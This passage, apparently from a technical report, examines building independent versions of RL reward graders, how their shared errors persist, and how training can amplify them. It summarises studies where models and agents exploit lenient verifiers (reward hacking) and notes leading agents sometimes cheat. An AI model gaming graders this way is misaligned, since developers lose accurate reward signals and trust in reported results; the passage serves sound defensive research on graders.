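They expected little benefit from switching between similar languages. Using C for one version and Pascal for another protects mainly against slips that are easier to make in one of them, such as typing = instead of == in C. Using a very different language can do harm. In one experiment, programmers who had to write a control program in the logic language Prolog used it to imitate an ordinary language. Littlewood and Strigini thought this probably made the program less reliable without making it usefully different. AI models can also struggle with unfamiliar languages. In Almeida's 3n+1 task, 66% of the models' Pascal programs failed completely, compared with about 15% in the other three languages.

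Choosing people with different personalities does not seem to help either. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments that found no benefit from combining different styles of thinking but some benefit from using different techniques.

Reactor designers go further with functional diversity, in which two safety systems measure different physical quantities to detect the same emergency. Two graders can sometimes use a similar approach. Suppose the question is to find the positive number $x$ for which $x^2 = 2x + 15$. One grader compares the response with the reference answer, 5. The other checks that the response is positive and satisfies the equation. The second grader needs its own specification, but it can expose a mistake in the answer key. This works only for questions whose answers a program can check without a key.

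In Littlewood and Miller's model, assigning authors different methods helps when those methods tend to fail on different inputs. None of the three studies of AI authors tested this. Ron's team suggested no algorithms, and Nogueira's third prompt asked for an unconventional solution but left the choice of method to the model. Telling one agent to compare answers symbolically and another to evaluate them at high numerical precision may well achieve more, but a developer would have to test it.

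### Libraries, examples and old code

Separate authors can still build their programs from the same parts. Littlewood and Strigini list common software libraries among the reasons why even functionally diverse systems fail together. The risk is obvious for graders of mathematical answers, because a few libraries do most of the difficult work. If two teams' graders both call Math-Verify, and it rejects a correct expression because of a full stop, both graders will reject that expression, however different the rest of their code is. Using a different programming language has a practical benefit here, because a grader in Java cannot simply import SymPy, so its author has to find or write something else. The experiments did not measure this benefit separately.

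Agents may use a library even when their instructions imply they should write the code themselves. Acher and Jézéquel found that a few of their chess engines called an existing chess library instead of implementing the game. Such a program may pass every test, so a developer has to check its dependencies to notice the library.

Shared code can also come from the project itself. Hickey's five drawing programs rely on an interpreter of about 12,500 lines that he first wrote in Python with AI help and then reused or translated for the other versions. This made the project feasible for one person, but a mistake in the interpreter's logic could survive each translation. Hickey acknowledges that his implementations are not independent.

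Translating the original grader has the same drawback. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early AI system for N-version programming that did this deliberately. The system used a language model to rewrite 30 existing C functions in C or Go, and kept only the 234 variants that a verification tool could prove equivalent to the originals. These variants protect against compiler bugs, since a compiler may mistranslate one variant and not another, but they also reproduce any fault in the original's logic. A developer who tells an agent to "rewrite this grader in Rust" gets similar protection from compiler bugs and very little from grading errors.

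If both authors debug their graders on the same hundred sample responses, they will repair the same faults and overlook the same gaps. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when tests are few and potential faults are many, it may be better to give each version different tests. The boundary cases in the specification are an exception, because every version has to return the agreed verdict on them.

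### Rules for choosing the authors

1. Start with the strongest author available, and measure how often that author's grader is wrong on responses whose correct verdicts are known. A second version by a much weaker author mostly adds disagreements that the developer then has to investigate.
2. For the second version, use a strong model from a different developer. Do not count another run of the first model, or the same model with a new prompt, as a separate author. An extra run costs little and may still reveal an ambiguity in the specification, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence.
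3. If mistakes in the grader would be costly, pay a person to write one version without an AI assistant. Where that is too expensive, the person can at least write the parts that most graders find hard, such as extracting the final answer and handling units.
4. Assign different methods for those hard parts. Choose a second language only if the author is good at it, and mainly to prevent the versions from using the same libraries.
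5. Give each author a workspace that contains only the specification and that author's own sample responses. Block access to places where an agent could download the old grader, its tests or the other version.
6. Before comparing verdicts, list everything the versions have in common. Include libraries that other libraries load, helper functions, sample data, and any published grader that an author consulted. Remove each shared item from at least one version if possible.
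7. If two candidates for the second version are about equally accurate, keep the one that shares fewer errors with the first on responses whose correct verdicts are known.

Sometimes the sixth rule is impractical. Both graders may need SymPy, for example, because writing a new algebra library would introduce more faults than it avoided. The developer should then treat the two as a single grader for every response that reaches SymPy, and check a sample of those verdicts by hand.

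## Comparing the versions and settling their disagreements

Once a developer has two graders by different authors, they can be compared back to back. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes a study of this method by Knight and Susan Brilliant. The method is attractive mainly because it saves labour. Ordinary testing requires someone to work out the correct output for every input, whereas back-to-back comparison needs people only when the outputs differ, so a computer can run millions of tests unattended.

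Brilliant and Knight also collected early examples. The developers of the Airbus A310's flap software skipped testing individual modules because they considered the two versions the most stringent test of each other. Researchers at Karlsruhe compared their three reactor programs after all other testing and still found 18 errors. Bishop found that ten of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing came from the specification, so comparing versions is likely to lead to corrections in the specification as well as in the programs.

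### Collecting the responses

Most of the inputs should be real outputs from the model the graders will score, since these contain the formats and mistakes the graders will have to handle. The outputs should be collected more than once, because training changes them. In the training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers audited their tasks and graders beforehand and then kept auditing them using the model's own attempts. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks.

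The developer needs to supplement real outputs with new boundary cases, because both teams have already seen the ones in the specification. For *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents, four reviewers wrote unusual but legitimate solutions, which can expose false rejects. They also looked for shortcuts that pass without completing the task, which expose false accepts. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) recommends submitting an empty response to every task, since any task where it scores above zero has a flaw.

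A program can generate many more cases. Xin started with 4,990 correct answers and a set of 43 rewrites. A checker is wrong if it rejects an answer after a rewrite that leaves the value unchanged, such as adding a full stop, or accepts one after a rewrite that changes the value, such as adding 1. Because the correct verdict is known in advance, these answers can expose a mistake that both graders share, which comparing the graders alone cannot do.

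*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a similar method on the graders of 40 scientific tasks. Rajan damaged the outputs of the reference solutions in 780 ways, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and five of the graders accepted something clearly wrong. One gave full reward to a table with all its locations missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value. An AI agent that had up to an hour per task to attack the graders finished four of these five tasks and got no reward on any of them, so systematic damage can find errors that an attacker misses.

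### Running the graders and keeping records

Each grader should run in its own process, with its own libraries and a time limit, so that a crash in one cannot affect the other. Xin allowed five seconds per answer and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. This distinction is especially important when most responses are wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran jsonschema, a library that checks structured data, on 80 faulty tool calls (requests from a model to other software). The library failed to parse any of them, so it accepted none and appeared to have a perfect score.

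For each response, the developer should save the full text, the version number of each grader, both verdicts and the text that each grader judged. Saving only a reference to the response is risky because the file it points to can change. Rajan's program was meant to block a set of incorrect solutions, which it looked up by their position in a results file. A later run had regenerated that file, so 19 of the 20 solutions it used differed from the ones Rajan had verified, and no error message appeared.

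### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Two graders may disagree hundreds of times for only a few reasons. If both return the text they judged, the developer can first group the cases where they extracted different answers. Fixing the cause of the largest group and rerunning the graders shows which disagreements remain. In one of Ray's tests, a deliberately loose checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker before the final answer eliminated 72 of these false accepts, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the other 28.

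The next step is to decide each group according to the grader's purpose. The table gives invented disagreements between two graders built from the answer-checker specification plus a rule that answers must be in their simplest form.

| Reference | Response | Grader A | Grader B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 1,200. | 0 | 1 | Accept. A stops reading at the comma. Repair A. |
| 298.15 K | 25 °C | 1 | 0 | Accept. B converts units by multiplication alone, which does not work for Celsius. Repair B. |
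| 7 | 9^(9^9) | error | 0 | Reject. A runs out of time calculating the number. Repair A. |
| √2/2 | 1/√2 | 1 | 0 | The rules do not settle this. Choose a verdict, add it to the specification and tell both teams. |

The last row is a gap in the specification, not a programming error by either team. Ray found a similar case when testing Math-Verify on 100 responses, 60 of which were wrong by Ray's rules. The library accepted ten of those 60, and all ten gave the right value in running text but lacked the required final-answer marker. Ray counts these as false accepts but also describes them as a mismatch between two sets of rules. A developer who cares only about the value might want to accept them.

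After each correction, the developer should rerun both graders on all the old responses and some new ones, to check that the repair has not broken anything. Rerunning them can also uncover faults that were hidden before. In the 1986 missile programs, for example, two related mistakes about three points on a line caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. If the programs had returned only 0 or 1, they would have disagreed in the 194 cases where only the first was wrong and agreed in the 37 where both were. After the first program was repaired, those 37 cases would have appeared as disagreements.

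### Why the majority should not decide

When three graders each return 0 or 1, at least two always agree, but the majority can be wrong. For example, the two graders that rejected "1,200." were both wrong, for different reasons. If a third grader correctly accepts it and its team changes that grader to match the majority, the team will introduce an error into the only correct grader.

The missile programs written by coding agents suggest how often this could happen. If 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle mistake, as estimated earlier, then 13,236 of the possible groups of three include at least one program with the mistake. In 7,830 of these groups, only one program has the mistake, so the majority is right. In another 4,590, two programs share it, so a majority vote would reject the correct one. A developer who investigated every disagreement would find the mistake in both cases, and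 would miss it only in the 816 groups where all three programs contain it.

Bishop thinks some experiments may have found more faults than others partly because they handled disagreements differently. When researchers repeated the PODS reactor project, they analyzed all three programs after every discrepancy, and comparison found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as detected only if the majority of programs were right, and comparison found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. The PODS researchers also retested their programs after each repair, which probably helped.

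### Why an AI's opinion is not enough

Another shortcut is to have an AI model settle the disagreements. Rajan tested an AI judge on a similar job, using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In an audit of 49 software-repair tasks, the model first wrote wrong solutions to find tasks whose tests would accept them. For 11 tasks that appeared to need repair, it then wrote new tests to catch the wrong solutions, and a judge read each test and decided whether it would work.

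According to the judge, the new tests repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan later found that three of the 11 had never been broken, because the supposedly wrong solutions behaved like the correct one. The judge had marked seven of the other eight as repaired, but only one of those repairs worked when Rajan ran the tests.

In four variants of the experiment, the judge approved 92 tests, and Rajan could settle 61 of these approvals by running the tests. The judge was right about 31. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the correct solution and 16 passed on both the correct and the wrong solution. The judge had reasoned about what each test was supposed to do, without noticing that some tests used a wrong import path or expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

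A newer model might judge better, but running the code is still more reliable than reading it. For a mathematics grader, a short calculation can settle whether 25 °C equals 298.15 K. Whether 1/√2 is simple enough depends on the purpose of the training, so someone who knows that purpose has to decide. An AI model can still help by grouping disagreements and suggesting causes, because if a suggestion is wrong, the repair will usually fail to remove the disagreement.

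### When two correct graders disagree

*The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) describes how programs can disagree even when none of them has a fault. As Bishop explains it, programs that calculate with limited precision may get slightly different results, all acceptable. If the next step depends on whether the result is above a threshold, the programs may make different decisions.

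Suppose a specification requires graders to accept any answer within one part in ten thousand of the reference. When the reference is 10,000, the answer 10,001 is exactly on the limit. A grader that checks whether the difference is "at most" the limit will accept it, and one that checks for "less than" will reject it. The specification can prevent this disagreement by stating whether to accept an answer exactly on the limit.

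Two graders may disagree even when both teams implement the same tolerance rule. Suppose the rule accepts answers that differ from the reference by at most one ten-thousandth of the reference. If the reference is 0.3 and the answer is 0.30003, the difference is 0.00003, exactly the limit, so a grader that calculates with exact fractions accepts the answer. A grader that uses ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.3 or 0.30003 exactly. It calculates a difference that is too large by about one part in a trillion, so it rejects the answer. Changing the tolerance would only cause the same disagreement on other answers.

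Bishop considers such disagreements harmless in many control systems, where new measurements soon arrive and the programs agree again. A grader scores each response only once, but a response this close to the limit is rarely important. The main danger is that a developer will mistake the disagreement for a bug and make one grader imitate the other's rounding.

The simplest remedy is to avoid tolerances, as the answer-checker specification does, and to use exact arithmetic where possible. If a task needs a tolerance, the developer can label a narrow band around the limit as borderline and not count disagreements within it as faults. Bishop describes having the programs agree on intermediate values before they make a decision, but warns that this restricts how teams can design their programs. Giving every team the same comparison function, as Knight and Leveson did, prevents some rounding differences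 but adds a shared component.

### How repairs make the graders more alike

Comparison finds a fault only on the responses that the other grader judges correctly. Suppose a fault makes grader A misjudge a share $p$ of responses, and grader B is also wrong on a fraction $r$ of these. With the correct verdicts to hand, a tester would need an average of $1/p$ responses to find the fault. A comparison reveals it only on a share $(1-r)p$ of responses, so in the worst case it takes

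$$\frac{1}{(1-r)p}$$

responses on average. For a fault that affects one response in a thousand, this is 2,000 responses if $r$ is 0.5 and 10,000 if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1, the comparison never reveals it.

The worst case assumes that nobody finds B's fault first. If B's fault affects as many responses as A's, the comparison may reveal it earlier, and repairing it makes all of A's errors visible. Knight and Brilliant calculated that the average is then

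$$\frac{2-r}{2(1-r)p}$$

or 5,500 responses when $r$ is 0.9. They concluded that comparison is almost as good as knowing the correct outputs unless $r$ is very close to 1. In the missile experiment, they rarely saw two faults that caused exactly the same failures. But their analysis counts two different wrong outputs as a disagreement, and graders that return 0 or 1 have only one wrong output, so $r$ is higher for them.

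As the graders go through rounds of repair, they share a growing proportion of their remaining errors. In the invented answer-checker example, each grader was wrong on 2.5% of responses, and both were wrong on 0.74%. In 10,000 responses, we would expect about 355 disagreements and 74 shared errors. Suppose the teams repair everything that causes a disagreement but none of the shared errors. Each grader's error rate then falls to 0.74%, but both make exactly the same errors. The chance that one grader is wrong when the other is wrong rises from about 30% to 100%.

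Knight and Brilliant used this point to criticize an earlier analysis by Saglietti and Ehrenberger, which assumed that two versions are more likely to disagree than to fail identically. Knight and Brilliant accepted this assumption for the start of testing but not for the end, when the versions may no longer disagree. A second grader used as a safeguard during training is therefore unlikely to catch many of the errors that remain in the first.

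Copying code makes this worse. If team A fixes its handling of commas by pasting in team B's parser, A also gets any other faults in that parser. The coordinator should instead send each team the response, the correct verdict and the rule behind it, and let the team write its own fix. The graders will still become more alike, but they will not pick up each other's faults through copied code.

### What zero disagreements prove

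Suppose the repairs are finished and the two graders agree on 10,000 new responses. The responses have to be new, because the teams have already repaired the graders to agree on the old ones. If the graders disagree on a share $d$ of all responses, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent random responses is $(1-d)^n$. To find the largest $d$ that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

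$$(1-d)^n = 0.05, \qquad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n$ = 10,000, this gives 0.0003. The developer can be 95% confident that the graders disagree on fewer than three responses in 10,000.

The bound is weaker if the responses are not independent. If they are eight attempts at each of 1,250 questions, and the graders tend to disagree on all attempts at a question or on none, the sample contains little more information than 1,250 responses would. The safer conclusion is then only that the graders disagree on fewer than 0.24% of questions. The bound also applies only to responses like those in the sample, so it does not cover a hidden trigger that an attacker chose because it almost never occurs.

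Finding no disagreements also puts no upper limit on how often both graders are wrong. In the example above, the two repaired graders would agree on all 10,000 responses, but about 74 of the verdicts would be wrong. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposed a separate model for programs with few possible outputs because such programs can agree on a wrong output.

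To put an upper bound on the rate of shared errors, somebody has to check some of the agreed verdicts by hand. By the same formula, if a random sample of 300 contains no errors, the shared error rate is probably below 1%, and a bound of 0.1% would require 3,000 verdicts with no errors. It makes sense to sample the accepted responses separately, because a model can learn to exploit false accepts, and a sample of all responses may contain few accepted ones. This brings back some of the labour that comparison was meant to save.

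### Comparison, testing and code reading

The money for a second grader could instead pay for more work on the first. *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) compares several ways to use such resources. Fault tolerance keeps a system working despite its faults, for example by voting, while fault elimination finds and removes them.

One study examined which faults five techniques could detect in a set of separately written programs. The techniques were majority voting among versions, assertions (checks that a program performs as it runs), testing, code reading, and static analysis, which traces how data moves through a program without running it. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis on the same research, adds that the code readers didn't have the programmers' comments, so they had to work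 out what each part did from the code alone.

In Leveson and Shimeall's experiment, described in a 1988 account of their work, comparing the versions found 123 of 270 faults. Bishop reports that comparison did as well as any of the alternatives, but it missed more than half of the faults. Knight and Leveson told their critics that developers can't count on testing to find the shared faults that comparison misses.

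These results do not support replacing tests or code reading with a second grader. Unlike comparison, code reading can reveal a fault that every version contains, such as the missing story in the experiment on misleading models. A developer with a limited budget should probably have someone read the first grader and test it on answers with known verdicts before paying for a second.

### Direct evidence on rebuilt graders

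Ray's study comes closest to testing this method on graders. Ray wrote two checkers each for arithmetic, tool-call and short-program tasks. One checker contained deliberate faults, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response, and the other was stricter. Ray then generated responses designed to trigger the faults. On the arithmetic tasks, the faulty checker accepted 83% of wrong answers and the strict one accepted none, so comparing them revealed all the false accepts.

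Ray also showed that such faults are easy to exploit. A simple search program with access only to the faulty checker's rewards found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials on arithmetic tasks. Another program repeatedly kept and modified the response templates that earned the most. It reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict checker accepted 15% of its responses. Ray did not train any language models, so these figures do not show how quickly a real model would find the same exploits.

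The comparison worked so well partly because the same person planted the faults, wrote the checker to catch them and generated the test responses. Two separate teams would not know where to look, and they might both overlook the same fault. Ray's results therefore support comparing graders before training, but they are not evidence that rebuilding a grader from a specification produces one that is different enough.

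Other studies, including Xin's audit, compare graders that already existed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* compares three mathematics checkers, from Verl, Qwen and Hugging Face, by how many correct model answers they recognize. The graders in these two studies were not built from a common specification, so some disagreements come from programming errors and others from different ideas of what a grader should accept.

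A literature search found no published experiment in which separate teams rebuilt the same grader. Such an experiment would take fairly little work, because a grader is a short program and coding agents could write some of the versions. Researchers could give several teams the same specification, run the finished graders on several thousand responses with known correct verdicts, and count how often each grader is wrong alone and how often two are wrong together. They could then train a model on each grader to see whether the model learns to exploit the shared errors. For now, estimates of how often rebuilt graders fail together have to come from missile, aircraft and reactor software and from programming contests.

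## Combining several verdicts during training

A developer who runs several versions of a grader during training must combine their verdicts into one reward. Even after a thorough comparison, the versions will sometimes disagree, because the model keeps producing new kinds of answer. The developer can require every version to accept a response before rewarding it, follow the majority, average the verdicts, or leave out of training any response on which the versions disagree. These rules differ in how they treat errors that only some versions make, but none can correct an error that every version makes, and training may make such errors more common.

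### The floor set by shared errors

Suppose that a share $s$ of wrong answers fools every version, perhaps because of a gap in the specification. Each version also accepts any other wrong answer with probability $r$, independently of the other versions. If $k$ versions must all accept, the share of wrong answers that earns a reward is

$$F_k = s + (1-s)\,r^k$$

With $s = r = 0.01$, one grader falsely accepts 1.99% of wrong answers, two that must agree accept 1.01%, and three that must agree accept about 1.00%. The second version removes nearly all the unshared errors, so the third has almost nothing left to remove. $F_k$ never falls below $s$, however many versions the developer adds, because every version makes the shared errors. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these errors have a difficulty of 1.

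You can't tell from one grader's error rate how much a second would help. If $s$ were 0.1% and $r$ were 1.9%, a single grader would still accept about 2.0% of wrong answers, but two graders that must agree would accept only 0.14%.

The same analysis applies to correct answers. Suppose every version rejects the same 5% of correct answers, and each version independently rejects 5% of the rest. A single grader then rejects 9.75% of correct answers, which is close to the 10.4% measured for a rule-based checker in the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

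### Four rules compared

The table applies each rule to these error rates. The last column gives $J$, the gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers.

| Rule | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers refused | Gap $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1.99% | 9.75% | 0.88 |
| Two, both must accept | 1.01% | 14.3% | 0.85 |
| Three, all must accept | 1.00% | 18.5% | 0.80 |
| Three, majority | 1.03% | 5.7% | 0.93 |
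| Two, average | 1.01% in full, 1.96% by half | 5.2% in full, 9.0% by half | 0.88 |
| Two, withhold if they disagree | 1.01%, with 1.96% withheld | 5.2%, with 9.0% withheld | 0.93 for the rest |

Requiring two graders to agree halves the false accepts but raises the false rejects by almost half, because either grader can block a correct answer. A maliciously written grader could also block any answer its author chose. Adding a third grader causes more false rejects and prevents almost no further false accepts.

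The majority rule looks best here only because the example has no faults that exactly two of the three versions share. The circle mistake in the coding agents' missile programs shows that such faults exist. If all three versions must accept, one correct version is enough to block a false accept.

False accepts generally do more harm than false rejects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that damage to training rose 2.3 times as steeply with over-lenient verifiers as with over-strict ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies random grading errors. In its code-generation experiments at $J = 0.3$, as quoted by Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts.

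Suppose, as a rough assumption, that one false accept does as much harm as 2.3 false rejects. Requiring two graders to agree would then not be worthwhile in this example, because it prevents about one percentage point of false accepts but adds 4.5 points of false rejects. The rule is worthwhile mainly when the model could learn to exploit the errors it removes.

### What GRPO does with a split verdict

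Suppose that, in the earlier group of eight responses with two correct, one of two graders accepts one of the six wrong responses. If both graders must accept a response for it to earn a reward, this one gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, like the other wrong ones. If the developer averages the verdicts, it gets a reward of 0.5. The mean reward is then 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.43, so its advantage is +0.44, and training makes a wrong response more likely.

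Averaging does even worse on hard questions. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, but one gets a reward of 0.5 because one of the two graders accepts it. That is half the reward it would get if both graders accepted it, but the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is also halved. The advantage is +2.65 in both cases, so halving the reward has no effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, would preserve the difference.

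Withholding the response removes it from the group, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it directly. This is useful when one grader has wrongly rejected a correct answer. With the error rates above, 54% of split verdicts are on correct answers if the model answers 20% of questions correctly, and 95% are if it answers 80% correctly. Scoring every split verdict as 0 would therefore mostly discourage correct answers, and increasingly so as the model improved.

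Responses that language-model graders disagree about may be mostly wrong, as they were in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite. A developer can check a hundred split verdicts by hand, then score all split verdicts as 0 if most of the checked responses are wrong, or withhold them if most are correct.

Withholding a verdict when graders disagree also has drawbacks. If the graders keep disagreeing about units, the model gets little training on units. A wrong response that one grader accepts also doesn't receive the negative advantage that other wrong responses do, so such responses may gradually become more common.

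### When error rates can be multiplied

*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford course project by Budianu and Bejar, proposes an "agreement gate" that counts a response as a success only if both a verifier and a language-model judge accept it. If the verifier falsely accepts a share $p$ of wrong answers, the judge falsely accepts a share $q$, and their errors are independent, the gate falsely accepts a share $pq$. For two graders that each falsely accept 1.99%, this predicts 0.04%. In the shared-error example, the true rate is 1.01%, about 25 times higher.

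The project also gives a formula for errors that are not independent:

$$p_{\text{both}} = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,pq$$

Here $\rho$ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the second grader repeats all of the first one's errors. In the shared-error example, $\rho$ is about 0.5.

Budianu and Bejar tested the gate on recorded answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They randomly flipped 10% of an exact checker's verdicts and calculated how much weight the training algorithm would put on wrong answers. Their algorithm, MaxRL, gives extra weight to rare successes, so false accepts are especially harmful. With a simulated judge that erred 10% of the time, the gate reduced the weight on wrong answers from 30.8% to 4.0%. With a real language model judge that accepted about a quarter of wrong answers, the gate reduced it to 12.4%.

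But a random flip does not depend on the response's content, so the judge could not share the verifier's blind spot. The test shows how the gate can perform when independence is guaranteed. In the project's simulation of a much simpler learning problem, the benefit shrank steadily as $\rho$ rose and disappeared at $\rho = 1$. The students did not train a language model with the gate.

Measurements on language-model judges suggest that $\rho$ is often well above 0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. If two graders each falsely accepted 1.99% of wrong answers, both would accept the same wrong answer 0.86% of the time at a correlation of 0.42, and 0.18% of the time at 0.07. These figures are only illustrative, because the judges in that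 study were choosing the better of two responses, but they are a reason to consider an open-weight model as the second judge, provided it is accurate enough.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured something very close to the floor $s$. All nine of its language-model judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. No rule for combining their verdicts could have corrected those 51.

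There is a similar floor for graders that give scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the error of an average. If $n$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\right)$$

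The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. As the number of judges $n$ grows, the variance of their average approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

### Why shared errors can spread during training

The random inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not depend on what the programs did, so a shared fault that affected one input in a thousand at the start would still have occurred at about the same rate at the end. In training, the graders' verdicts determine which responses the model writes more often, so the share $s$ is only a starting value.

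A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model begins with 20% correct responses. Of the 80% that are wrong, 1% fool every grader, which is 0.8% of all responses. Treat correct responses, shared errors and other wrong responses as three kinds that compete, and let each round of training multiply the weight of kind $i$ by $e^{R_i}$, where $R_i$ is its average reward. After $t$ rounds, its share is

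$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{R_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{R_j t}}$$

This simplifies the approach in *Rate or Fate?*, which models training as a kind of natural selection among ways of answering. If two graders must both accept a response, wrong responses that exploit a shared error always earn a reward of 1. Correct responses earn 0.857 on average because the graders sometimes reject them, and other wrong responses earn almost nothing.

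| Rounds | Correct | Shared errors | Other wrong responses | Shared errors as a share of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.8% | 79.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 59.1% | 40.9% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary wrong responses with correct ones, and accuracy rises. Later, shared errors become more common relative to correct responses because the graders never reject those errors. The average reward rises throughout, even while accuracy falls.

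Shared errors grow because graders reject some correct answers, so stricter rules do worse. After 20 rounds, shared errors reach 62% if three graders must all accept, 41% if two graders must agree, and 11% if a majority of three is enough. If the model could learn to write its correct answers in a form that every grader accepts, correct answers and shared errors would both earn a reward of 1. Shared errors would then stay at 3.8% of accepted responses, although they would still come to make up nearly all the wrong ones.

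In real models, learning one kind of response changes the chances of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the share of errors among accepted responses grows, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response. Two effects determine this. The first always raises the share, and it strengthens as accepted errors become more common, because they then contribute more to each update. The second can raise or lower the share, depending on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If they instead favour correct responses over accepted errors strongly enough, the share shrinks.

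### Evidence from training runs

Wrong answers that a checker accepts can become common very quickly when a model can easily produce them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers, using a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response then earned a reward, so the models had little left to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

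The researchers halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only answers on one side of the right one. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the result was worse, seemingly because the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. The initial rate of false accepts was therefore a poor predictor of the damage. The tolerance that lets 10,001 pass for 10,000 is a thousand times tighter than the tightest one they describe, so it would be much harder for a model to exploit.

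Faults in real test suites may behave differently. Rajan found that the tests for 28.5% of a sample of software-repair tasks accepted a patch known to be wrong, but did not train a model on those tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a training experiment on simpler tasks and registered the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems. Five runs used the problems' original tests as the grader, about three per problem, and five used a separate suite with about 105 tests per problem. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite counted as a false accept.

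In the runs with the original tests, false accepts made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend over 400 steps. These runs earned 8.37 points more reward than the others, but their models were only 0.20 points worse on new problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Zhang then trained models from two other families for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of false accepts. The evidence is strong for one of these families, but a rise of four points in the other would probably have gone undetected.

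These errors probably didn't spread because there was no single trick to learn. Zhang examined all 2,821 false accepts from the first model, judged 48% to be wrong programs, and attributed most of the others to problems such as defects in the larger suite. In the largest cluster, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. A falsely accepted program also received exactly the same reward as a correct one in the same group, so the reward did not favour either. This resembles the case in the calculation where shared errors stay at a constant 3.8% of accepted responses.

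In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false accept, so only programs that failed the larger suite received positive advantage. This might have a larger effect with a larger model or a longer run.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rubric rewards, where a language model checks a response against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. On a separate medical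 benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

In the study, the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, so adding a strong judge with a veto might have blocked many of them. But both judges made the same kinds of error, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions. The rubrics also had gaps. Leading models that graded without the rubric preferred the original model's responses even to those of the model trained with the strong judge. A second judge with the same rubric would not reveal such gaps.

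Some models are slow to find exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of deliberately exploitable verifier, along with a secure verifier for comparison. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, but the models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the exploitable and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs.

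The choice of model mattered, however. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new problems without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B exploited under 5%. Qwen's slow learning is therefore weak evidence that other models would be slow to learn exploits, especially since the leading agents of 2026 are much more capable and sometimes cheat without any such training.

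*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) directly tested averaging the judgements of four language models, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but in long runs it still rose while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Gupta and Joshi found no reinforcement learning tests of more elaborate methods that adjust for correlated judges.

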